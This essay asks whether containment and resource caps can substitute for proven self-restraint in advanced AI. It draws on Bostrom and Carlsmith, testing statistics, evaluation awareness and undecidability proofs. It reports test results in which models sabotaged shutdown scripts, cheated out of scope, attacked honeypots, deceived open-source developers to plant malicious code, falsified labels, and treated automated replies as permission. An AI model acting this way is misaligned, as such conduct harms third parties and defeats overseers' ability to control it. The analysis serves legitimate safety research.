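# Whether Containment and Resource Limits Can Replace Demonstrated Self-Control in Powerful AI

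## What is being compared, and what would count as a substitute?

To keep a powerful AI system safe, developers can restrict what it can do by cutting it off from other machines and capping the computing power, time or money it may use. Or they can try to produce a system that stays within its limits even when nothing enforces them. Nobody can yet show that a system will do this over the long term, so some people conclude that outside restrictions are the only realistic safeguard. Others expect restrictions to fail if developers rely on them alone.

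Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a company's payment program. An agent is a program built around an AI model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. The engineer runs it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without free access to other machines or the internet. The sandbox contains a copy of the code and a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass, and the agent has two hours to finish.

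Suppose an engineer has an AI agent working in a sandbox, and one test still fails because it needs a software library on a server outside. The agent has found a password for that server in a configuration file. If the sandbox has no network route to the server, that external limit keeps the agent inside whatever it tries. If a technician has misconfigured the firewall and left the route open, the agent stays inside only through self-restraint, by treating the server as off limits and reporting the missing library to the engineer.

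The agent doesn't need ill will to leave the sandbox; fetching the library is just the quickest way to pass the test. The engineer also can't infer much about the agent's self-restraint from an uneventful run in a secure sandbox, because an agent with no way out stays inside whether or not it has any self-restraint.

### The basic terms

An external limit is a restriction that people impose on a system from outside and that should hold regardless of what outcomes training has led the system to pursue. Containment means arranging the system's surroundings so that it can affect the world only through permitted channels. A resource limit is a hard cap on what the system may use.

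| External limit | What it restricts | In the software example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | Contact between the hardware and other equipment | The machine stands in a locked room with no cable or wireless link |
| Network isolation | Connections to other computers | The sandbox has no route to the internet, or a route to one approved site |
| Permissions | Which files, tools and accounts the system may use | The agent can edit the copy of the code but cannot publish it |
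| Cap on computing power | Processors, memory or total operations | The agent gets one processor and a fixed amount of memory |
| Cap on energy | Electricity that the hardware can draw | The power supply cannot exceed a set level |
| Cap on bandwidth | Data going in or out per second | Only a short text report can leave |
| Cap on time | Length of the run | The sandbox shuts down after two hours |
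| Cap on money | Spending | The agent's account holds $20 for paid services |

Physical isolation, network isolation and permissions are forms of containment, and the caps are resource limits, but the two categories overlap. For example, a bandwidth cap that lets out only a few words a minute works much like containment. A cap on computing power while the system runs restricts what it can do with the abilities it has. Some critics of the race to superhuman AI want a cap on the computation used in training, which would restrict the abilities themselves.

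Self-restraint is a system's reliable tendency to stay within its authorised scope even when it could do otherwise. Alignment is the broader aim of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A poorly aligned system might do bad work within its scope, while a system that shares its users' goals might overstep to serve them. One route to self-restraint is a built-in limit, a feature of the system's goals or decision rule that makes it hold back. For example, a rule might make the agent stop and ask before it touches any machine that the engineer has not listed.

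Self-restraint also has to be demonstrated before anyone can rely on it. Developers usually test for it, but a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can make its test behaviour a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Whichever safeguard developers choose, they can explain their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

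### Bostrom's division and Carlsmith's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about systems far better than people at all intellectual tasks. He treats the matter as a version of the principal-agent problem in economics. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, illustrates that problem with a buyer who hires someone to view houses. The buyer cannot easily check whether the person viewed any, and the person mainly wants the fee. Engineers who build an advanced AI are in the buyer's position, but their agent may become far more capable than they are.

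Bostrom's remedies fall into two groups: capability control, which restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), an online commentary, says capability control aims for a system that cannot threaten people "whatever its motivations might be".

He lists four kinds of capability control, including boxing, stunting and tripwires. Boxing is a form of containment in which engineers put the system behind physical barriers or restrict the flow of information, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Stunting limits the system to slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires shut a project down if, for instance, detectors pick up a forbidden radio signal or the system's abilities come near a threshold.

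Incentive methods, the remaining kind, are harder to classify as external limits. In one, the AI's final goal is to collect secret numerical tokens that its operators release one at a time. The first token is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on. All the tokens after the next one are therefore worth only 1% of what is left, so the AI would gain little from a long scheme to secure them and would put the next token at risk. But this works only on an AI that values the tokens. The IEET summary notes an apparent overlap with motivation selection, and this dependence on the AI's values is enough of an overlap to exclude incentives from the external limits, which should hold whatever the system wants.

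Motivation selection also has four varieties, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method*. Direct specification means writing down the rules or values. Domesticity means giving the system modest, narrow goals, and it comes closest to a built-in limit. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure the system uses to work out what to value. Augmentation means starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable and raising its abilities.

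In a series of essays in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction between option control, which shapes the options an AI agent has, and motivation control, which shapes its motivations. He is concerned with agents that "go rogue" by seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended, and he illustrates the choice they face with a human example. An employee considers hacking her company's payment system and thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million and a life on the run, and if she fails, she may face the police. She would have to lie and steal to try it, and her alternative is to keep doing her job.

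Carlsmith sets this out in words, but it comes down roughly to a comparison. She goes ahead if

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

where *p* is her estimate of the chance of success, *A* is how much she values the pay-out, *F* how much she wants to avoid failure, *I* how much she objects to what the attempt requires, and *S* how satisfied she is with carrying on. All are on her own scale of value.

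External limits mainly lower *p*, while self-restraint appears chiefly as a large *I*. An agent has nothing to gain by trying if *p* is zero, however small *I* is, and it will pass up even a certain success if *I* is large enough. Claiming that external limits can replace self-restraint therefore means claiming that engineers can hold *p* near zero for every seriously harmful option, including those they have not thought of. Because an agent may overrate its chances and try anyway, the limits have to block attempts as well as discourage them.

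In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith says an agent's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. In the software example, an agent that cannot work out what the password is for cannot get into the server, even if the route is open. If the engineer swaps in a more capable model, that option appears without any change to the sandbox. A limit that is strong enough for one system may therefore be too weak for its successor. Carlsmith's notion of environment covers both the developer's own premises and the wider world. He also distinguishes oversight, which resembles prison guards, from static barriers, which resemble the bars.

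Carlsmith uses "capability control" to mean only the part of option control that limits an agent's abilities, while Bostrom also includes boxing the agent. Elsewhere, Carlsmith uses "control" and "alignment" for roughly the same contrast as options and motivations.

Carlsmith thinks the debate has focused too much on two extremes: AI systems that people could trust no matter what options the systems had, and safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. Ordinary societies combine milder forms of both, making crime difficult and unlikely to succeed while also teaching children that it is wrong.

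### Three claims about replacement

A substitute for self-restraint has to keep the system within its scope even if the system has no self-restraint, while leaving it free enough to do useful work. Switching the system off would meet only the first requirement. The two requirements are in tension. Carlsmith points out that people can get an advanced system's main benefits only by giving it certain means of action, which makes it harder to block dangerous options.

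The answer also depends on what people hope to control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that writers on the loss of control often don't define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and one of its conditions is that the goals of a system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. By that definition, the engineer is not fully in control if an agent quietly botches the repair, even if the agent never leaves a sound sandbox. External limits might replace self-restraint as a protection against overstepping, but they cannot replace the rest of alignment.

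Even within that narrower job, people conflate claims of very different strength. The strongest is that external limits can permanently replace self-restraint, however capable systems become. Bostrom rejects this claim. In remarks that appear in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he says limits could be useful in the initial stages of development, but he does not expect them to hold a superintelligent system "forever, or even for a short time". Carlsmith is slightly more open to the claim. He thinks a hardened environment could in principle hold even a superintelligence, but he expects this to require safe access to superhuman help, because a superintelligence might use strategies that people can neither foresee nor detect.

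A weaker claim is that external limits can replace self-restraint for a time, or up to some level of capability. Carlsmith comes close to this claim. He is most hopeful about restricting the options of early, weaker systems, whose work could then speed up safety research, but he says heavy reliance on option control "should be temporary" and should give way to a mature science of motivation control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, likens capability control to slowing AI research. Capability control helps while people look for a better solution, but a less careful developer may meanwhile build an unconstrained system that overtakes the constrained one.

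This claim depends heavily on measurement. Someone has to notice when a system is nearing the level at which the limits stop working, and the system might deliberately underperform on the relevant tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

The most modest claim is that external limits are one safeguard among several and don't replace self-control. Carlsmith recommends pursuing both motivation control and option control as far as possible, so that each is a separate layer of defence. Part of the appeal is that if two safeguards each fail independently once in a hundred times, both fail together only once in ten thousand. But this calculation is wrong when a single fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the engineer mistakenly lists the outside server as part of the project. The firewall then lets the agent through, and even an agent with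 perfect self-restraint connects to the server, because its instructions say the server is within scope.

Evidence for or against one of these claims may have little bearing on another. If a sandbox has contained today's agents for a year, that is some evidence that containment can replace self-control temporarily, but very little evidence that it can do so permanently. An escape through a misconfigured firewall is evidence against relying on that sandbox alone, but it is no reason to stop using sandboxes as one layer of protection. If no test could ever establish self-restraint, that would not show that external limits are sufficient, because both safeguards could be inadequate.

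### Why the question matters now

When Bostrom's book came out, the systems in dispute were hypothetical. By February 2025, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the preconditions for rogue behaviour, including the ability to search over plans and carry one through. Developers also want agents that can take on longer jobs, which leave more time for detours. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computing power, even if that would help, but an agent on a week-long project might.

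Companies have started to address the problem in their safety policies. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 policy lists autonomous AI research, evaluation awareness and awareness of monitoring as examples of capabilities that could enable a loss of control. In July 2026, during a test that was supposed to be isolated, OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, California governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up two AI safety laws. That work may include a "kill switch", a blunt form of external limit.

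## Can testing show that a system will restrain itself over the long term?

The obvious way to demonstrate self-restraint is to give a system many tasks and count how often it oversteps. Suppose the engineer with the payment program runs the agent on 10,000 repair jobs, each with a tempting way out of the sandbox, and the agent never takes one. That is a good result, but it leaves more room for failure than most people would guess, even if the test jobs perfectly represent the agent's later work.

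### What a clean record rules out

Let *p* be the chance that the agent oversteps on any one job, and suppose that the jobs are independent of each other. The chance of a clean record over *n* jobs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a fairly high *p* could still get through by luck, so statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

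Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

For the agent that completed 10,000 jobs without a failure, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. If the company then gives it a million jobs a day, the test result is consistent with up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't establish that.

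| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures also depend on the testers noticing every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*), so testers who miss half can claim only a bound of 6 in 10,000. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, read the transcripts of its hacking tests for signs of cheating. Even so, they say only that, to the best of their knowledge, no model got away with it.

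Showing that a system will never overstep during a long period of use takes far more testing. Suppose developers want a 99% chance of no failures in the next *N* tasks. The failure rate then has to be below about 0.01/*N*. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 300*N* trials without a failure, so the test has to be about 300 times as long as the period of use.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. A common target for the most critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical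 testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They also didn't think developers could solve the problem by combining several separately written versions of a program, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone starts with no useful knowledge of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time *t* without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, the program therefore has about a one in two chance of running for another year without failing, and about a one in eleven chance of running for another ten. Any greater confidence must come from something besides the test record, such as knowledge of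 the design.

Not every task requires the reliability expected of aircraft. An agent that oversteps once in 10,000 jobs may be tolerable if overstepping means reading a file it didn't need. The arithmetic alone also doesn't favor external limits, because a sandbox that has survived 10,000 escape attempts has the same upper bound on its failure rate, 3 in 10,000, as an agent that has passed 10,000 tests. If engineers can be more confident in the sandbox, it must be because they know more about how it works or can prove things about it.

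### How AI differs from aircraft software

The rule of three holds only if the test cases resemble the cases in use, the system stays the same, and it does not behave differently when someone is watching. Engineers can often meet these conditions for conventional software with effort, but all three are doubtful for AI.

How often a model misbehaves in testing can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1.5 in 10,000. In 10,000 runs of the baseline version, without that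 explanation, it falsified labels in 17, more than ten times the bound. The bound applied only to runs with the explanation, so a developer who had tested only those and assumed it also held for the baseline would have badly underestimated the baseline failure rate.

One remedy is to draw test cases from real work. But ordinary work rarely includes a serious temptation, so testers may go through thousands of tasks without learning much about how a model would respond to one. They can instead build situations in which misbehaviour is likely. For example, in April 2026 AISI described a test that places a model partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research and checks what it does next. Testers learn much more about behaviour under temptation this way, but the failure rate they measure no longer estimates how often the model would fail in use.

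AI systems also change more often than the software in a plane. Developers retrain models, and their customers change the instructions and connect new tools. The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one released to the public. After AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same series, OpenAI replied that the institute had used a pre-release version and that the public one had tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Strictly speaking, every such change resets the count of clean trials to zero. Developers can argue that the new system is similar enough to the old one for the earlier trials to count, but they need evidence of that similarity.

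### Models that notice the test

Some of Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to recognise the test. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports how often a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, showed awareness of being in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases over one experimental training run. The paper also includes evidence that this awareness reduces covert misbehaviour.

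Rates of evaluation awareness reported in 2026 are higher in some settings. OpenAI replayed tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's output showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because of this awareness and because it had only three days for the work.

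These percentages cover only the awareness a model puts into words. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and can do harder tasks without writing any reasoning, so the real awareness could be higher. Researchers may eventually be able to check a model's internal workings instead.

Testers have tried to make tests more convincing, with mixed success so far. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. But AISI researchers have also produced simulated coding sessions that four leading models could barely tell from real ones, even when asked to.

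When OpenAI removed every replayed task in which Astra or Sol had voiced suspicion of being tested, its monitor still flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about 57% less often than Sol. This suggests Astra's advantage on those tasks is at least partly real, though unspoken awareness could contribute to it.

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because it might make models look worse as well as better. As OpenAI acknowledges, a model that believes its surroundings are fake might do things that it would avoid in the real world. A tester who finds signs of awareness therefore doesn't know whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than the measured one.

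### Restraint needs an opportunity

Even if a system never suspects it is being tested, the test has to give it a chance to overstep, as the secure sandbox example showed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, separates two claims about superintelligent agents: that they might gain a real option to take power from humanity, and that they might be motivated to use it. Current tests involve systems that don't have this option, so their failure to seize power is no evidence about what they would do if they could.

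This makes the case for trusting a system somewhat circular. Developers want evidence of self-restraint before they loosen the external limits, but the most relevant evidence would come from a system already free of them.

Testers have several ways to give a system a chance to misbehave, and each has a drawback. They can leave a real opportunity, but a failed test may then harm real people. They can plant a fake one, called a honeypot, but a capable model may recognise that it is fake. Or they can offer real opportunities for minor misconduct and extrapolate to serious misconduct. Carlsmith's employee, who is tempted to hack the payroll for $10 million, might have a perfect record with the petty cash. That record is some evidence about her character, but it comes from situations where she could take far less money.

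Honeypots can still provide strong evidence that a system lacks restraint. If a model takes the bait with no reason to suspect a test, one run is enough to show that it will sometimes overstep. Evidence that it won't overstep accumulates much more slowly, for the reasons above.

### What the tests have found

In May 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran one of the best-known early tests. It put models in sandboxes with a script that would shut them down and told them to allow the shutdown. The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models* reports that Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied in all 100 runs, while three OpenAI models interfered at least once. Of the three, Codex-mini interfered most often, sabotaging the script in 12 of 100 runs.

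By the rule of three, 100 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and Palisade's follow-up gave reason to take that possibility seriously. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) also found sabotage by Gemini and Grok models, and rates of up to 97% in some set-ups. The rates varied widely with the wording of the instructions, which suggests that the sabotage came partly from a conflict between the order to finish the task and the order to allow the shutdown. The sabotage is therefore weak evidence that the models had a settled aim of staying switched on. But the variation also means that a clean record under one wording is little evidence of how a model will behave under another.

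More recent tests have checked whether models stay within scope during hacking challenges. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, where cheating meant taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%.

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is much more restrained than Sol. In one test, the company set extremely hard hacking problems and planted a honeypot in the surrounding test infrastructure, where the agent could steal an answer instead of solving the problem. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at the maximum reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI says that it had not trained Astra on such honeypots, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, Astra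 applied what it had learned to an unfamiliar situation, as developers hope models will. OpenAI warns that zero attacks on two planted services do not show that the model would respect every boundary.

AISI's tests of Astra suggest the opposite. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each of which the institute's researchers ran five times. In each scenario, the agent had to solve a hacking challenge on specified machines, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the agent, so no real system was at risk. The researchers also switched off the filters that would normally block hacking, to see how the model behaved without them.

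AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people build into their own. Astra sometimes created fake identities, deceived the simulated developers of an open-source project and tried to slip malicious code into it, to solve a challenge that didn't include the project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts Astra's rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended because the budget ran out, so longer ones might have produced higher rates.

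| Test | What counted as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: honeypot | Attacking a planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: blocked command | Trying to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: warnings at work | Looking for a way around a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: message board | Following improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
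| OpenAI: office tasks | Causing a harmful outcome that the user did not intend | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Souly and colleagues: supply chain | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

All of these tests ran without some or all of the usual safeguards around the models, and their designers chose difficult situations, so the percentages don't predict everyday behaviour. The results also differ on which model is more restrained. A developer who saw only the first five rows would conclude that Astra was a clear improvement, but the last row supports the opposite conclusion. Perhaps OpenAI's training taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone but not other people's projects. That would explain both results, though nobody has established it.

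Part of the problem seems to have been how Astra read its instructions. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra then attacked in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. This large drop suggests that Astra had often assumed that anything its instructions didn't mention was allowed. But it still attacked in about 8% of runs after the researchers had ruled this out.

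In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. A restrained agent should ask. But the only reply was an automated message telling Astra to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra took that as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

The main weakness of the study is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody real will suffer, the results matter less. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the "errors" it found in the simulation were not errors. For instance, it claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake.

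An earlier, less realistic version of AISI's test, which OpenAI describes in the system card, produced attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. If Astra attacked mainly because it recognized the simulation, the attack rate should have fallen in the more realistic version, but it rose. The two versions may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Other tests have found restraint. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research, but did so openly. AISI later found no unprompted sabotage by Astra either.

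In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, about half as often as Sol. That is only 0.063% of tasks, but at a million tasks a day it would mean roughly 630 flags a day. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret key to read messages without asking.

AISI's researchers conclude that defences beyond alignment, such as sandboxes and monitoring, are increasingly critical, while OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection in a large public release and says "there is no substitute for this". A test can't count failures that nobody has thought to look for, and AISI based its scenarios on incidents that had already happened. Help Net Security quotes AISI's caution that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

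Tests have at least stopped one release. On September 28, 2026, the day AISI published its results, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the same kind of behaviour AISI had seen in GPT-6 Astra. These are press accounts, so it is hard to say how much worse the new model was than GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing its exact failure rate, whereas it would have needed a convincing upper bound on that rate to trust the model with more freedom.

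### Irving's doubts about more capable systems

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist at AISI before he co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that studies superintelligence alignment. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2026, he told Tom Reed that the leading companies have broadly similar plans. The companies train models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will.

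His main worry is that all the evidence comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" as models overtake the people who supervise them, and no existing data comes from after that point. This is the most serious form of the problem of unrepresentative test cases. More trials would reduce the statistical uncertainty about today's models but would not test a superintelligence.

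Irving gives an example from his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, in about 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it had become fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism when answering questions but would readily write racist poems.

Irving and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, were already arguing about this around 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving describes it, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving accepts that better models may also be better at applying what they have learned to new situations, and Astra's honeypot result partly supports this, but he thinks developers rely on it too much. When a model turns out not to be capable enough, developers notice and try again, but they may not get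 a second attempt after a serious alignment failure.

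## Can long-term self-restraint be proved?

A proof could give developers assurance that testing can't, because it can cover infinitely many cases while testers can only try a finite number. For example, nobody has to check every even number above 2 to know that none of them is prime. If someone could prove that the agent repairing the payment program never leaves its scope, the engineer could stop worrying about rare failures and about whether the agent had recognised a test.

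### What a proof would have to cover

The proof would need a formal statement of what "staying within scope" means. Suppose the engineer defines it as never opening a connection to a machine that isn't on an approved list. That rule is precise enough for a proof, but an agent could obey it and still delete every customer record on an approved machine. "Never do anything the engineer would object to" would forbid the deletion, but nobody knows how to express it mathematically.

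Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. He doubts that human intentions and values supply a single, stable target for anything broader. He also thinks developers have to fix the target in advance. If people work out what the developers intended only after something goes wrong, they can call almost any bad outcome unintended, and there is nothing definite to prove.

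Proving that an AI will obey a rule against harming people requires a model of the world as well as the computer, while a rule about network connections requires only a model of the computer. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work may seem harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. An earlier proof that the work was safe would then rest on a wrong model of biology, even though its mathematics was valid.

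Finally, the guarantee has to last. Developers retrain the agent, and it may rewrite its own code or build other agents. A proof about one version doesn't apply to a later version unless it also covers every change in between. The proof must also cover any programs or agents that the agent creates, because an agent that never contacts the outside server itself could write a program that does.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

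Some researchers believe that mathematics rules out a proof of long-term self-restraint. Their arguments go back to Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem. The problem is to build a checker that can read any computer program and its input and correctly predict whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day.

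Turing proved that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or loop forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop. Its prediction would be wrong either way. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure can answer every case correctly in a finite time.

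In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Never contacting an unlisted server is one such behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

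Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Turing's trick directly to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They imagine a model that contains a copy of the program meant to verify its alignment, runs that program on itself, and misbehaves if it passes.

### The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the best-known use of these results in AI safety. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. This requires a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that determines whether program *R* will harm people when run on data *D*. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the program if the answer is yes and runs it otherwise.

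To show that no perfect version of Harm can exist, they take any program *T* with any input *I* and build a new program around it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

If *T* halts, HaltHarm moves on to its second line and does harm. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches that line, and *T* itself does no harm because it is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when *T* halts, so anyone with a perfect harm checker could use it to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

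To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume it could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

Despite the title, this result is more about checking behaviour than about physical confinement. The journal version starts by assuming that people have perfectly contained the system. Experts then examine it and decide whether to let it out, and the theorem shows that no general procedure will always give them the right answer. Keeping a machine in a locked room with no cable doesn't depend on such a procedure, because the room blocks harmless and harmful actions alike. The room fails to meet the definition of containment only because the definition requires letting harmless actions through.

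A checker can let some programs through without ever approving a harmful one if it approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest. It will also reject some harmless programs, so it isn't the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, but say these will always have some error rate. They don't mention that every error could be the rejection of a harmless program.

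The wording has encouraged people to read too much into the result. The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), calls "such containment" impossible in principle. The journal version narrowed this to "total containment" but kept the title, and one of the institutes involved announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* (Max Planck Society).

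The theorem gives no reason to rely on self-restraint instead. If "harms humans" is replaced with "leaves its authorised scope", the same proof shows that no general procedure can identify every program that will restrain itself.

### Proofs about one program

The main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) is that a developer only needs a proof about the program they want to use, not a procedure that works for every possible program. Pythagoras' theorem has been proved, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

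Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, which would make checking it as hard as checking every program. CSER replies that engineers could build the system not to run arbitrary programs. It also points out that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet people act for reasons and are not inherently unpredictable.

The reply is logically sound, but the restriction would seriously limit today's agents. The agent repairing the payment program, for example, spends much of its time writing and running code. CSER itself warns that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice even if no theorem implies that it must be.

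*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) still makes the stronger claim, arguing from Turing's and Gödel's results that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But although no method can predict the behavior of every program, this doesn't show that a particular AI is unpredictable, even if it is powerful enough to run any program.

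Real computers also have finite memory, while Turing's proof assumes an unlimited supply. In principle, someone could check a finite machine by going through every state it can be in, but there are far too many states to do this in practice. An input of ten characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰ possible values. A million computers that each checked a billion values a second would need about 38 years to check them all. Each additional character would multiply the time by 256, and the engineer's description of the bug is probably hundreds of characters long.

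Mathematicians can often avoid this by reasoning about many cases together, but they have no method that is fast for every neural network. Großmann cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. In practice, the time all known methods take can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Results for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are even worse. These are worst cases, as Großmann says, and a developer may be able to choose a network that is easier to check.

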